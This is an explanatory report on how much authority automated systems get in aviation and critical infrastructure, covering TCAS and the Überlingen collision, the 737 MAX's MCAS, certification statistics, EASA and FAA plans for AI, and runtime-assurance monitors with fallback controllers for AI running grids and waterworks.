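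Pilots have no time to discuss a TCAS instruction before following it. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, write that designers assume a standard pilot who starts to respond within five seconds. An aircraft in level flight then needs about three more seconds to reach the required climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the instruction comes 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, this pilot's aircraft will have moved about 710 feet up or down by then. If the pilot spends 15 seconds checking with the controller before responding, it will have moved only about 460 feet.

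### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet, near the German town of Überlingen on Lake Constance. A control centre in Zurich managed the airspace there.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes a Zurich controller with very little support. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years, so he was covering two workstations and busy with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich.

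| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
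| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |

When the first instruction to climb came, the Tupolev's copilot pointed it out. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

According to the FAA, the investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it had learned. The Tupolev crew's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator's manual followed FAA guidance to obey TCAS. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory international rules among the causes.

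Judging by the recorded heights, almost any consistent rule would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. If both had ignored it, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. The danger came from having two authorities at once, which had nearly caused a disaster in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller there confused two flights and told the crew of a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. They obeyed despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft was also descending, as TCAS had instructed. A last-moment dive avoided a collision but seriously injured nine people.

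Three months after the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be made to follow TCAS whatever the controller says. International rules now require this. Under the version Britain applies, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow the system's instruction immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

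Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the rule also bars the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During that time the controller is not responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others that the manoeuvre affects. TCAS therefore has more authority over the controller than over the pilot, who still judges whether the exception applies.

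### How often crews obey

Crews may not follow an instruction even when they are required to. Michalski and Drozdowski, of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe's airspace to check how crews responded. They examined 1,176 first instructions that lasted at least eight seconds.

Crews had correctly followed only 37.9% of TCAS instructions after eight seconds, by a strict method that compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed TCAS required. This method penalizes a pilot who was climbing fast when the instruction to descend arrived. An adjusted method, which allows for reaction time and how quickly an aircraft can change its path, puts correct responses at 55.0%. In another 31.4% of cases, the crew responded in the right direction but too weakly. Compliance was lowest for instructions to climb or descend, at no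 more than 33% by either method.

Few crews seem to have done the opposite of their TCAS instructions. The figure is about 1% under the adjusted method and much higher under the strict one, but Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may count late responses as opposite ones. Radar also updates only every four seconds, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The broad finding is less uncertain because earlier research also supports it.

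Their study did not investigate why crews fail to comply, but lack of practice is a plausible reason. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and about 1,250 first instructions, or roughly one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about once a decade. Training does not always make up for this lack of practice. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that about 5% of pilots involved in non-compliance reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

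TCAS is still worth having. *TCAS RA not followed*, by Blajev and Drozdowski, gives an estimate that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to about a fifth, and notes that better compliance would cut it further. One way to improve compliance is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, as Airbus does with a function that links it to TCAS. The pilot can still disconnect it, but the manoeuvre no longer depends on the pilot acting, as it does in an older cockpit.

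### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Designers also rely on pilots to correct a machine's mistakes, and those of the Boeing 737 MAX overestimated how quickly pilots would do so. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the pilots' manuals did not describe the software.

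On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading from that sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the switches on the control column, and each time it started again a few seconds later. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Pilots formally had authority over MCAS because they could disable it with two cutout switches. A Lion Air crew did so the day before the first crash, on the aircraft that later crashed, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But pilots first had to work out what was happening. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active, so this natural reaction no longer worked.

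Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Boeing kept this assumption even though, according to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by making the stabiliser move in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In the real flights, that fault also set off speed and height warnings and shook the control column to warn of a stall. According to Aerospace America, the NTSB found that multiple alerts can increase workload, and that this combination did not prompt the pilots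 to carry out the right procedure immediately. In remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

Boeing had tested how quickly pilots responded when the fault was easy to diagnose, but the accident crews had to identify it among several alarms while struggling to control the aircraft. The NTSB also criticised the FAA's guidance for letting manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on the effect of multiple alerts. It made seven recommendations, including tests that cover all the alerts a failure might produce. Endsley told Congress that a separate review by an international group of aviation authorities had also cited neglect of human factors.

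Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act bars the FAA from delegating its checks on a critical system to a manufacturer's staff until the FAA has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot.

When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again, a month before the Act, it required MCAS to compare two sensors, to activate only once each time the nose rises too far, and never to push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots. These changes make the four-second assumption much less important, because a pilot who reacts slowly now faces only one limited push. Limiting MCAS in this way is more reliable than expecting pilots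 to react faster.

### Flights with one pilot at the controls

Airlines could save money if one pilot flew the cruise while the other slept, and eventually if one pilot flew the whole way. Automation would have to take over part of the missing pilot's work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas from a group of research bodies led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. The study concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying the cruise with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying it with two. It is even harder to demonstrate this for a whole flight with only one pilot.

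A pilot alone at the controls may fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and has nobody to catch a mistake. A colleague who has just woken thinks slowly for some minutes, which is a long time in an emergency. The researchers did not prove that flying with one pilot is unsafe, but aviation usually puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change, so the lack of proof that it is safe was enough to hold it back.

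At Überlingen, the Boeing's copilot had left his seat for the lavatory 12 seconds before the traffic advisory, so the captain was alone when the first instruction came. According to the BFU, he started down within about two seconds and reached the required rate of descent 12 seconds later. But he did not tell the controller, partly because the radio channel was busy. The report went out 23 seconds after the instruction, when the copilot had returned. A person working alone can do the most urgent task well and have no capacity left for the next. The Zurich controller, also alone, noticed the conflict too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft.

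### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Regulators approve a new airliner system based on how bad each possible failure would be and how often it may occur. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. The last column of the table shows how long a test would have to run without a failure to give 95% confidence that the system meets the target failure rate.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Failure-free test hours needed |
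|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The target of one in a billion comes from old accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and shared the allowance equally among them:

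(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000.

Aviation rules prohibit designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however rare the fault is. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, because it expected the pilots to react in time to correct it. If it had assumed that they might not, the failure would have counted as catastrophic, and the rules would have prohibited a design that relied on one sensor.

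Engineers can often show by calculation that physical parts meet the target. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two such sensors that fail independently will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation doesn't work for two copies of one program, because they contain the same mistakes and will fail together.

Testing the finished program is no substitute, as a standard piece of statistics called the rule of three shows. If a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

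e^(−λT).

To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs a result that would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were λ. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, or about 3. The test must therefore last

T ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

If the failure rate λ is one in a billion per hour, the required test time T is three billion hours. Flying continuously, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of 10,000 would need 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, any significant change to the software would restart the count.

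Littlewood and Strigini also argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that, if nothing else is known about a system, one that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for as long again. A million hours without failure are good evidence about the next million hours but almost none about the next billion.

Simulators can run many hours in parallel, but they include only the situations their makers thought of. Boeing's tests, for example, left out important alarms. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that none remain.

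### Why learned behaviour is harder to prove

Regulators get around the testing problem by relying on evidence about how engineers built the software. For the most critical programs, engineers write down everything the software must do, trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and test every condition that can affect a decision. They also look for code that serves no requirement. This process gives reviewers reason to believe that the program does what its specification says and nothing else, although it doesn't produce a measured failure rate.

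A neural network breaks the link between the requirement and the code. One type of system listed by Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* is a network that finds the runway in a camera image. Engineers can write the requirement "find the runway", but they use machine learning because they can't write out which patterns of pixels count as a runway. Training sets the millions of numbers that produce the network's behaviour, and no single number implements a requirement that a reviewer could check. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that such behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements, and that nobody can separate it from the data and the learning process that produced it.

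EASA instead asks for evidence about the data. The developer must define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the training examples represent them, and test whether the system copes with new examples and small disturbances. The approach is sensible but supports a weaker conclusion, because a set of 100,000 runway images may include fog, snow and low sun and still lack a combination of them that misleads the network.

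Mathematical proof can help check small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked experimental networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that chose avoidance manoeuvres for drones. They proved that the networks never gave certain kinds of wrong advice within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed, and they found a case in which one network broke a desired rule. A faster proof method alone would not solve the problem, because what a runway looks like is much harder to express mathematically than distance or speed.

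EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards AI based on written rules and logic. Such systems may be less capable, but reviewers can read their rules.

Systems that follow fixed rules can also be unsafe. MCAS contained no machine learning and moved the stabiliser as specified, but its designers had misjudged what would happen when a sensor gave a false reading and the crew was busy. Machine learning adds another source of doubt, because reviewers may not know what the system will do even when their assumptions about the crew are right.

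### What EASA and the FAA propose for AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people:

| Level | What the system does | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information | No direct interaction, and no link to a decision |
| 1 | Assists with information or decisions | Decides |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Works with the system and oversees it |
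| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

On this scale, TenneT's congestion tool would be at Level 1, and the Australian bidding software would be at Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely people supervise it. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, splits Level 3 in two. A person can override a 3A system but not a 3B system, which would have full machine authority. According to Mitchell, EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or 3B systems before 2050.

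Aviation's first general rules for AI are still a draft, NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA's page describes the draft as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from a prepared set of data, but excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

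The draft also limits what AI may do within those levels. EASA told Halldale that it would at first restrict how critical an AI system's function can be. For now, this avoids the hardest part of the one-in-a-billion problem, because a system whose failure cannot be catastrophic does not need that level of proof. EASA also said it would not let certified systems keep learning in service. Developers would instead retrain a system on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled change.

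Level 3 appears only in guidance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and covers advanced automation, including operations in which the responsible person is elsewhere or not present. EASA took comments until 12 August and describes the paper as exploratory, so the paper does not permit anyone to operate such a system.

The general rules will have little practical effect until EASA connects them to its existing regulations on aircraft, crews and air traffic control. A second proposal is supposed to do this, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as its expected date. EASA's September 2026 summary of its work lists NPA 2025-07 and the concept paper but no second proposal, so the plan may have slipped. In the meantime, developers have some route to certification through special conditions, which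 are requirements written for a particular design. EASA was already using them in AI certification projects in 2023.

The FAA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance, published in 2024, sets out principles rather than a scale of levels. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm, and relying on existing certification rules and industry standards as far as possible. It separates "learned" AI, which is fixed once training ends, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and needs continuing checks. EASA's draft bars "learning" AI from certified use.

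The two regulators also describe the human role differently. EASA writes of cooperation between people and AI, and even of human-AI teams. The FAA's roadmap warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because a tool cannot take responsibility. The wording could matter later because a "teammate" that makes decisions sounds closer to holding authority than a tool does. But neither regulator has proposed general rules that would let a learned system overrule a pilot.

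The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, told Halldale that human operators must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and objected even to limited operational authority for AI. But at a congressional hearing in 1992, the main US pilots' union said it wanted TCAS to be a last-resort system that crews trusted completely and treated as mandatory. Supporting TCAS while opposing AI authority is reasonable if pilots object to systems whose decisions nobody can fully explain. That position would be harder to defend if a learned system had a much better record than the people it overruled, though by the rule of three, establishing such a record for rare disasters could take a long time.

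### Conditions for giving a machine authority

TCAS has authority under conditions that many AI systems do not yet meet. Its behaviour is specified, and its range of instructions is narrow. It tells a crew to change or hold their vertical speed for less than a minute, and the other crew can count on receiving a matching instruction. If a system could choose among thousands of actions on a power grid, operators of neighbouring systems would find it much harder to predict what it would do. Designers might narrow the range by placing a simple monitor around a complex controller, so that they need to prove only that the monitor works correctly.

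A machine must be proven before it is given authority, and the proof must cover the people who work with it. The Eurocontrol figures suggest how far practice can differ from what was assumed, even when the law is clear and the task is simple. An operating company that wants its staff to obey an automatic instruction within five seconds should measure how many do so in a realistic emergency drill with all the alarms sounding. If only half do, the safety case should assume that only half will in a real emergency.

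Training must also be the same for everyone whose actions interact. At Überlingen, each company's procedure made sense alone, but together they led to a collision that killed 71 people. The same problem could arise at a border between electricity grids. A system might instruct one grid company to raise output and its neighbour to cut it. If only one of them had trained its staff to follow the system over a telephone call from the other's control room, the result could be worse than if both had ignored the system.

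Aviation law also requires accidents to be investigated. The BFU's stated purpose was to prevent future accidents, and its report expressly left blame and liability to others. Its investigators had the flight recorders from both aircraft, the cockpit conversations, the radar data and the data stored in the Tupolev's TCAS unit. They used these to trace the accident second by second and establish that TCAS had worked but the rules for using it had failed. Without the recordings, investigators might have concluded that the Tupolev's crew had ignored a warning, and the contradictory manuals might have stayed in use.

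Investigators of an accident involving a machine-learning system would need the sensor data and the exact software version that was running. Feeding the data back through that version should reproduce the decision, even if nobody can explain it. If the system had kept learning in service and nobody had saved each version, the one that made the decision would no longer exist.

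## Fixed limits and backup controls for AI in services that cannot stop

A stock exchange can suspend trading for 15 minutes without much harm, but stopping a power grid causes a blackout. If an AI system running part of the grid goes wrong, another controller has to take over at once. Engineers plan for this by setting limits that the AI system may not cross and keeping a simpler controller on standby.

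### Which services have a safe state

A halt protects people only if the service can stop in a safe state. The main international standard on industrial safety equipment defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event" (quoted in Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). A state that is safe against one hazard can therefore be dangerous for another. Closing a water tank's inlet valve prevents an overflow, but it leaves a town short of water if the tank is nearly empty.

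The table compares four services on two conditions that made market halts useful: a measurable trigger and a pause that does little harm. It also lists the narrow actions a machine could have authority over, as TCAS does over a climb or descent.

| Service | Measurable trigger | Harm from a 15-minute stop | Narrow automatic action | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Frequency, voltage, current | Severe | Disconnect a line or a block of customers | For one line or power station, but not for the whole grid |
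| Drinking water | Tank level, pressure, chlorine | Small while the tanks hold water | Close a valve or stop a pump | Yes, for some hours |
| Rail | Train speed and position | Usually small | Apply the brakes | Yes, a stationary train |
| Telecommunications | Traffic, failed connections | Severe for emergency calls | Restore the previous settings | Only a working earlier configuration |

Of these services, rail is the most like a stock exchange, because automatic equipment can brake a train without the driver's consent and staff then have time to find out what happened. But whether stopping is safe depends on the hazard, since a burning train should leave a tunnel before it stops.

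Electricity grids have excellent triggers and narrow actions, but they are poorly suited to a halt because a pause does harm and restarting a whole grid can take many hours. Load shedding is the closest they have to a halt.

Many safe states are also safe only for a limited time. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Ringkøbing Fjord in Denmark, where operators use 14 gates to keep the water between 0 and 25 centimetres above a reference level. Closing every gate keeps the North Sea out, but streams still bring in about 5,160 cubic metres a minute in January. That raises the water across the fjord's 290 square kilometres by 2.6 centimetres a day. If the water started in the middle of the range, keeping the gates closed would be safe for about five days.

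### How runtime assurance works

Where a service cannot stop, the backup has to keep it running. Runtime assurance is a design in which a simple, verified monitor replaces a complex controller with a safe backup before the system crosses a limit. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, it works like this:

1. The AI controller proposes an action, such as a pump speed.
2. The monitor works out whether the backup could still keep the system within its limits after that action.
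3. If it could, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, a switch gives control to the backup, which follows fixed rules that engineers have verified.
5. When the system has regained enough margin, the switch returns control to the AI.

In step 2, the monitor must switch while the backup can still keep the system within its limits. Engineers call a state recoverable if the backup can do this. A system can be within its limits now and already be unrecoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time.

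The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot fainted in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fighter dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. During the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

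That system worked without predicting what a pilot might do, and a monitor can work the same way with a neural network. Engineers have to prove only that the monitor, switch and backup work. The proof gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and it remains valid when the supplier updates the AI. This avoids much of the difficulty that aviation regulators have with certifying learned behaviour. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

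### A tank with a 9-metre limit

An invented water tank shows how to choose the switching point. The water must never rise above 9 metres, and with the inlet fully open it rises by at most 0.1 metre a minute. An AI system controls the inlet. The switching level is

limit − (fastest rise × time the backup needs).

An automatic valve that needs 3 minutes to close must take over by 8.7 metres (9 − 0.1 × 3). A person who needs 12 minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and close the valve by hand must take over by 7.8 metres (9 − 0.1 × 12).

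If the town also keeps at least 5 metres of water in reserve for fires, the AI system can use the range between 5 metres and the switching level.

| Backup | Time needed | Switching level | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic valve | 3 minutes | 8.7 metres | 3.7 metres |
| Practised operator | 12 minutes | 7.8 metres | 2.8 metres |
| Operator out of practice | 20 minutes | 7.0 metres | 2.0 metres |

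If the company relies on a practised operator instead of the valve, it loses 0.9 metres, or about a quarter of the usable range. In a tank with a floor of 1,000 square metres, that is 900 cubic metres of water that the company can't store when electricity for pumping is cheap. The company could keep the operator and recover some of the range by fitting a narrower inlet. If the water rose at only 0.05 metres a minute, the operator could take over at 8.4 metres, but the tank would take twice as long to fill.

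The monitor also needs a margin for changes between its readings. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to subtract the largest possible change in one interval from the threshold. If the monitor reads the level once a minute, it must trigger the automatic valve at 8.6 metres instead of 8.7.

These margins assume the worst case, which may be rare. If the water is rising by only 0.02 metres a minute, the valve would not need to operate until the level reached 8.94 metres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in more complex systems, where switching rules that engineers calculate beforehand need little computing power but can become too cautious. A monitor that measured the inflow could switch later, but it would need another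 sensor and a more complicated proof.

### Standards that accept the design

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out how to build such a system for aircraft. The standards organisation wrote it mainly for drones. The standard offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage, and ASTM expects this to help with functions that conventional methods cannot certify. The developer must still show that the monitor, switch and backup meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. A person may serve as the backup if the design gives them enough time.

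For industry more generally, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. It also covers the much bolder use of AI inside a safety function. A conventional valve can still prevent a tank from overflowing when AI controls only the inlet, but the last protection depends on learned behaviour if AI decides when that valve closes.

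Egawa and Mariani's account of a late draft includes an option for engineers who have neither a conventional backup nor known limits. They can run several AI systems and combine or vote on the outputs, using different teams, training data and hardware to make shared mistakes less likely. This is weaker than a verified backup, because nobody can be sure that these differences will prevent shared mistakes in an unfamiliar emergency.

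TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, keeps the same scope, according to BSI, the British standards body. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

Regulators seem to be moving towards the same design, an independent check that can refuse an AI system's action. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, find that guidance and research in nuclear power, aviation and space converge on it. They work for a company that builds systems of this kind, and they acknowledge that their sources range from a proposed rule to academic papers. But their technical argument for independence is sound. An AI system's own confidence can't serve as the check, because the system may be confidently wrong in conditions it has never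 encountered.

### Trials on grids and in waterworks

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a monitor called a "shield" on a small simulated grid. A neural network chose actions such as disconnecting a line, and the shield simulated each action one step ahead and blocked it if a line would overload. A run lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. In the stress test, the grid also lost a line.

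| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak load on a line | Average actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 121% of limit | 0 |
| AI with shield | 158 | 114% of limit | 23.6 |
| Two-level AI with shield | 200 | 85% of limit | 0.25 |

The shield made the grid last three times as long but did not keep the lines within their limits, probably because it could block an action without having a good replacement. According to Malik's appendix, the shield replaces a blocked action with doing nothing, which does not help a line that is already overloaded. It also checks only one step ahead, so it misses overloads that build up more slowly.

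The two-level AI, which separated broad plans from the check on each action, did best, and the shield rarely had to intervene. In ordinary conditions, a shield around random actions kept the grid running for only 102 steps, fewer than the 164 the AI reached with no shield. A monitor can't make up for a poor controller unless the backup can run the service by itself. These results come from one author's simulations, and the published text still contains a drafting note about replacing the charts, so the exact figures need confirmation.

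In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022) put a neural network in charge of a simulated microgrid, a small local power grid, with a backup controller that could take over. They proved mathematically that the backup would keep the microgrid safe, and they used the proof to derive the rule for when to switch to it. The simulated microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network.

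Water companies can experiment more easily because they usually have more time. In the Danish study, a simulation of the fjord, the learned controllers met the safety requirements and a simpler baseline controller did not. The controllers acted every ten minutes and could learn a new strategy every six hours, when a weather forecast arrived. An operator could review decisions at that pace, so the reason to use AI here is to plan better rather than to act faster.

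An AI system has also controlled chemical dosing at a working drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. It adjusts the dose of coagulant, which makes fine particles clump together so that filters can catch them. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports 13% less chemical use and 15% less water wasted in cleaning the filters. RL Core, which supplies the system, reports in *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* that the AI sets doses by itself "within operator managed guardrails" and that the plant now responds to changes in one hour instead of 12. These figures measure savings and speed, and provide little evidence about rare failures.

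Other projects are at an earlier stage. *Digital twin innovation cuts energy costs in water purification*, from the US government laboratory ORNL, describes a miniature water-purification plant. A digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the real plant, updates the plant's settings at least once an hour. Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first in the United States. Automatic control of a reactor does not require machine learning, so the test is better evidence about remote control than about AI.

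### Where the method fails

A monitor protects only against the hazards that engineers set limits for. The tank's monitor would keep the water below 9 metres even if the AI left the water standing so long that the chlorine wore off. Malik's shield calculates the load on power lines, but the Iberian blackout began with high voltage. A shield that checked only for overloaded lines could have approved every action that day until power stations started to disconnect.

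The limits also depend on a model of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model. Suppose a storm makes the tank rise by 0.4 metres a minute, four times the rate the designers assumed. From 8.7 metres, the water reaches the limit in 45 seconds, but the valve still needs 3 minutes. The Danish model has a similar weakness, because it uses monthly average stream flows and leaves out extreme rain and sudden snowmelt, the conditions in which the gates matter most.

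Faulty sensors can mislead the AI and the monitor at the same time. If the only level sensor sticks at 8.2 metres, both will treat the tank as safe while the water keeps rising. Adding identical sensors may not help, since *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicates remain vulnerable to shared design faults. A separate float switch, which the water lifts at 8.7 metres, would be better because it works on a different principle.

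It is harder to choose what a monitor should do when sensor data are missing. In *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) tested a decision-support tool on records from a Danish wastewater plant in which 42.6% of the sensor data were missing. A monitor that switched to the backup at every gap would rarely leave an AI system in control of such a plant. A monitor that kept using the last reading would have to allow for the worst change that could have happened since. If the tank's level was 8.3 metres four minutes ago, it could be 8.7 metres now.

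Several controllers can each obey their limits and still cause an overload together. Suppose ten batteries share a line that can carry 100 megawatts, and each may supply up to 15. If they all supply 12 megawatts, none breaks its limit, but the line carries 120. A limit of 10 megawatts each would prevent this, but it would leave most of the line's capacity unused whenever only three batteries are selling power.

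*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proposes a contract for each controller that states what it guarantees to the others and what it assumes about them. The batteries could then share the line's capacity as long as their guarantees never added up to more than 100 megawatts. Contracts suit a grid with many owners because they do not require anyone to see inside the software. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) expects that grid operators may be unable to verify every new controller and that manufacturers may refuse to reveal how theirs work. However, somebody still has to allocate and enforce the guarantees, and one battery that breaks its contract can undermine the safety of the rest.

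The backup may also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the safety guarantee holds only if the backup and the switching logic run correctly in every control cycle. Backups can deteriorate unnoticed because they are idle most of the time. Suppose the tank's valve seizes once every ten years on average, and staff find out only when they test it. With yearly tests, a seized valve goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the tank has no working backup about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to 0.4%.

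A backup can also depend on the system it is supposed to replace. When an error shut down the network of Rogers, a large Canadian telecommunications company, in July 2022, its engineers had trouble reaching the equipment because their management network depended on the network that had failed. A waterworks could make the same mistake by connecting its AI system and its backup to the same power supply.

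### Falling back to people

Many operating companies will name their staff as the final backup. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries gave advice on this in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary. Its main recommendations on backup are that companies should:

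- build in a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds of poor performance at which the AI system gives way to a non-AI one
- add AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI system, to existing safety procedures
- agree with suppliers on when the operating company can turn AI features off

The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They also advise companies to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

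That advice works for the Danish gates, where ten minutes pass between actions, but neither it nor manual fallback can work for a controller that has to act within a second. A company can use the tank formula to tell which case it faces. If the time a person needs to respond, multiplied by the fastest rate of change, uses up most of the safe range, the company needs an automatic backup, whatever its procedures say about manual control.

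CISA and its partners share Bainbridge's concern about lost manual skills and recommend training people to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. New York officials have also raised the issue. A headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes a state audit that found a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI.

In the tank example, if lack of practice slows the operator's response from 12 minutes to 20, the safe switching level falls from 7.8 metres to 7.0. If the company left the level at 7.8, the manual backup would fail, because the water would pass 9 metres before the operator finished. Timed drills would reveal the slower response, and the company could then retrain the operator or lower the switching level.

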